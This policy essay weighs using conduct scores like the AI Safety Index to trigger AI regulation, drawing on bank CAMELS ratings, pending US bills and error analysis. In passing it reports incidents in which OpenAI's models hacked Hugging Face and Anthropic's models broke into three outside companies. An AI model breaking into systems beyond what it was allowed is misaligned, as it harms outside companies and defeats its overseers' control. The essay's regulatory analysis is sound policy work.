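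Computing power and revenue are crude measures of danger, but companies can usually tell in advance whether a law based on them will apply. California's SB 53 makes this predictability an explicit goal. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

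A trigger based on the AI Safety Index would do badly on two of these criteria. A developer can't know before training a model how seven reviewers will grade the company the following summer. Outsiders could look up the grade but couldn't fully check it, because the Future of Life Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

### What Congress is considering

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to basing scrutiny on conduct. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report on them at least every six months. The organization would decide how often to report based on how severe the risks were and how they were changing, so it might assess a developer more often if its safety measures looked weak.

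The bill would also let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer couldn't pass its annual audit just by promising very little. The department could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if a small developer found a way to train a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover that developer.

In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but the bill's duties would also apply to other developers. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena,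 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill's effect on state laws is also unsettled. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the bill would override new state duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, and named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A November version of the summary said the bill would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

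An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in late November. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release. The draft would require audits twice a year and protect auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That protection would remove one of the few penalties an auditor could face for being too lenient.

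In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. It would require large developers to undergo annual audits and CAISI, the government's testing body, to evaluate models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint also doesn't define the "severe risk" on which several duties depend.

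Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Test results would then have legal force, but each would show whether a particular model met a minimum standard, so a company wouldn't face restrictions for ranking below a competitor.

### The case for a conduct trigger

Two companies with the same revenue and computing power can differ greatly in how carefully they work. If a regulator can't inspect every company, it should inspect the careless ones first.

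Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers and can inspect five a year. Two are careless, and each has a 40% chance of a serious hidden fault. The other eight are careful and have a 5% chance each. Assume that an inspection always finds a fault if there is one:

- If the regulator chooses at random, it finds 0.6 faults a year on average.
- If it inspects both careless developers and three careful ones, it finds 0.95.
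- If a poor score leads it to inspect only one careless developer and four careful ones, it finds 0.6, no better than chance.
- If it can afford to inspect all ten, it finds 1.2 and doesn't need a score to choose among them.

This argument is strongest when there are many companies. American bank supervisors oversee more than 4,000 insured banks, so they have to set priorities. Khan counts about five frontier developers and thinks the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. With so few companies, a score is more useful for deciding how deeply to inspect each one.

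Regulators could also ease requirements for developers that score well, such as by auditing them less often, which would give developers a reason to do more than the minimum. If an annual audit costs $1 million, a developer audited every two years instead would save an average of $500,000 a year. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, so regulators might have to offer something more valuable, such as faster approval of new models. But a larger reward would also give developers more reason to game the score.

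The summer's incidents show the danger of giving high-scoring developers too much relief from legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, so a rule that excused the two highest-ranked developers from inspection would have excused them both. That month, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*).

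This doesn't prove the ranking was wrong, since lower-ranked companies may have had incidents they never noticed or disclosed. But Anthropic found its break-ins by looking for them, and a company would have less reason to look if it could lose its exemption over what it found.

Freedman and Hadfield conclude that licensed outsiders should do the checking, and they support the FRONTIER Act. Hadfield helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that backs the bill.

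### How bank supervisors grade conduct

The closest precedent for a conduct trigger is the rating that American supervisors give every bank. Examiners review a bank's loans and records and interview its managers. They grade its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, and the initials of these six components give the rating its name, *CAMELS*. They also give an overall grade, which depends on their judgment and isn't a simple average.

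A bank's overall grade affects how often examiners return. Banks normally have a full examination every 12 months. A smaller bank with an overall grade of 1 or 2 can wait at most 18 months, if it also has enough capital and good management.

Grades also affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance. Under rates introduced in 2023, an established small bank with an overall grade of 1 or 2 pays between 5 and 18 cents a year for every $100 on which the insurer charges it. One graded 4 or 5 pays between 18 and 32 cents. The exact rate depends on the component grades and financial ratios, which makes much of the premium change gradually.

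Some companies that own banks lose the freedom to make certain acquisitions or start new activities if a bank's overall or management grade falls to 3 or worse. Supervisors usually take formal action against banks graded 4 or 5.

A bank can't normally publish its CAMELS rating. This reduces the risk that a bad grade will frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and it stops banks from advertising a good one. But customers can't use the ratings, and outsiders can't easily check them.

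Researchers with access to past bank ratings have tested how well the ratings predict failure. The economists Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found in 1998 that a statistical model using banks' regular financial reports usually predicted failure better than a rating more than about six months old. Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez found in 1999 that confidential information from a bank examination could stay useful for one and a half to three years.

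These findings are compatible, because an old rating can contain information that isn't in the financial reports and still predict failure less accurately than newer reports do. An AI rating would probably go out of date faster, because a developer can replace its main model within months.

Banks complain most about the management grade, because it depends heavily on the examiner's opinion. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also criticized it as subjective. The complaint has some support, because examiners do differ. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues reported that when federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same banks, the federal supervisors downgraded them almost twice as often.

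But subjective grades can contain important warnings. In the summer of 2022, supervisors lowered Silicon Valley Bank's management grade to "fair", which restricted its parent company's expansion. The bank failed the following March. Supervisors had identified a real weakness but hadn't made the bank fix it in time.

AI developers could object to an assessment of their safety culture for the same reason that banks object to the management grade. Their objection would be stronger than the banks' if the assessment came from an index compiled mostly from public documents. Bank examiners can read confidential files, and researchers can check the examiners' grades against later failures. Almost 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013 alone. Nobody has a comparable record for AI developers, and many harmful failures would have to occur to produce one.

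New York is in a good position to borrow from this system, because its AI office will be part of the department that supervises the state's banks. The RAISE Act lets the office require more reporting, but it doesn't create a confidential rating.

### Errors at the cutoff

Suppose a law ordered extra audits for any developer with a true score below 1.0 on the AI Safety Index. The published score is only an estimate of the true one. If the true score is *d* points from the cutoff and the standard error is *σ*, the chance of putting the developer on the wrong side is

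Φ(−*d*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a bell curve. At the cutoff the chance is 50%, and at one standard error away it is 16%.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish a standard error. If the reviewers' opinions of a company typically differed by half a point, the average of seven would have a standard error of 0.5/√7, or about 0.2. The table treats the published scores as the true ones and shows how often a repeat of the exercise would misclassify companies:

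| Standard error | December 2025: average number wrong, of 8 | December 2025: chance of at least one | July 2026: average number wrong, of 9 | July 2026: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 76% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 88% | 0.6 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 92% | 1.0 | 69% |

The December results are worse because five of the eight companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17. A legislator choosing the cutoff couldn't have known where later scores would cluster.

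The law could allow for error by ordering extra audits only for companies that score below 0.67. With a standard error of 0.2, a company with a true score of 1.0 would have a 5% chance of getting them. But a company with a true score of 0.8, which should get them, would avoid them 74% of the time. Requiring two bad scores in a row would have a similar drawback, and it would delay the audits by months.

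A revenue threshold also treats companies of nearly equal size differently, since a company with $499 million in revenue can avoid duties that apply to one with $501 million. But accountants can measure revenue much more accurately than reviewers can measure carefulness, so a company close to the threshold at least knows why it falls on one side or the other.

### Careful companies with dangerous models

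A conduct score leaves out how much damage a model could do. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing $10 million in harm, and a careful one has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 million from the careless developer and $100 million from the careful one. A law based only on conduct scores would give the careless developer more duties.

Something similar could happen with the companies in the current index. Z.ai scored far below the three leading American developers in July, but its GLM-5.2 also made much less progress in CAISI's simulated network attack than the most capable American models did with their safeguards off. If a good safety policy fails to stop a determined attacker or the theft of a model's weights, a more capable model can do more damage.

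Supporters of a conduct trigger can answer this by proposing that capability or size decide which developers a law covers, and that conduct only affect how closely the regulator watches them. Bank supervisors do much the same. Small and large banks have different basic rules, and a good CAMELS grade doesn't exempt a large bank from the rules for its size.

### Who decides, and how a company can object

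The U.S. Constitution limits Congress's ability to give government power to private companies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 2025 the Court let a private company help run a telephone subsidy program because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but only the department can restrict the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this division because it uses private expertise but leaves emergency intervention to the government.

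If a law automatically gave extra duties to any company with a D, the government would no longer decide which companies had them. The rater could change a company's duties by adding an indicator, without a vote or public consultation. One of the AI Safety Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a ban on superintelligence. A law that gave a company extra duties partly because it hadn't endorsed one would also invite a free-speech challenge.

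A court might uphold some uses of private ratings, since American financial rules relied on credit ratings for decades. EU law restricts giving broad discretion to outside bodies, under limits its Court of Justice set in *Meroni* (1958). A safer law would let a regulator consider a private score but require the regulator to make and explain its own decision.

The company also needs a fair chance to object. A legislature can set a general revenue threshold without hearing from every business it affects, but a decision that one company is unsafe usually requires notice, reasons and a chance to respond. The procedure required depends on what the company could lose, how likely the decision is to be wrong, and what extra safeguards would cost.

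The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come with protections for developers. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Department would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the department could renew a final order if it made a new finding.

Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors in an audit without letting them influence its conclusions. A company can't effectively correct the errors behind a letter grade if it doesn't know who gave the grade or why. For an index to have legal force, its publisher would have to disclose much more of the reasoning behind the grades, at least to the company.

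A legal right to appeal has limits. Banks can appeal their ratings under a 1994 law, but the legal scholar Julie Andersen Hill found that they seldom did so and seldom won. Slow appeals would be a further problem for AI, because a developer might replace a model before, say, a nine-month appeal ended.

### Using scores to direct inspections

Regulators could get some of the benefits of a conduct trigger by using scores in milder ways. The mildest is to require an explanation. If an outside test found that a model often leaked personal data, the regulator could give the developer 30 days to dispute the result or say what it would do about the leaks. A developer with an undeserved bad score would lose some staff time and suffer a little embarrassment.

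The state laws already require a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish a justification within 30 days. A company that weakened its framework's promise to pause development would have to do this whatever its overall score. Specific events like this are often better triggers for legal duties than average scores, because the company and the regulator can both see what happened.

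Scores could also affect how often auditors visit. Suppose every large developer had an audit each year, and those scoring below 1.0 had a second one. With the December 2025 scores and a standard error of 0.2, an average of 1.2 companies would pay for an extra audit they didn't deserve, which would cost the industry about $1.2 million if each audit cost $1 million. A company with an undeserved good score would still have its annual audit. If good scores instead excused companies from audits, a careless developer might go years without one.

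The regulator should consider both conduct and capability when deciding whom to inspect first, and give recent incidents more weight than an old grade. It should also inspect some developers at random, so that highly ranked ones can't count on avoiding inspection. Random inspections would show whether low-scoring developers have more faults, although this could take years with so few companies. If low-scoring developers don't have more faults, the regulator should stop using the score.
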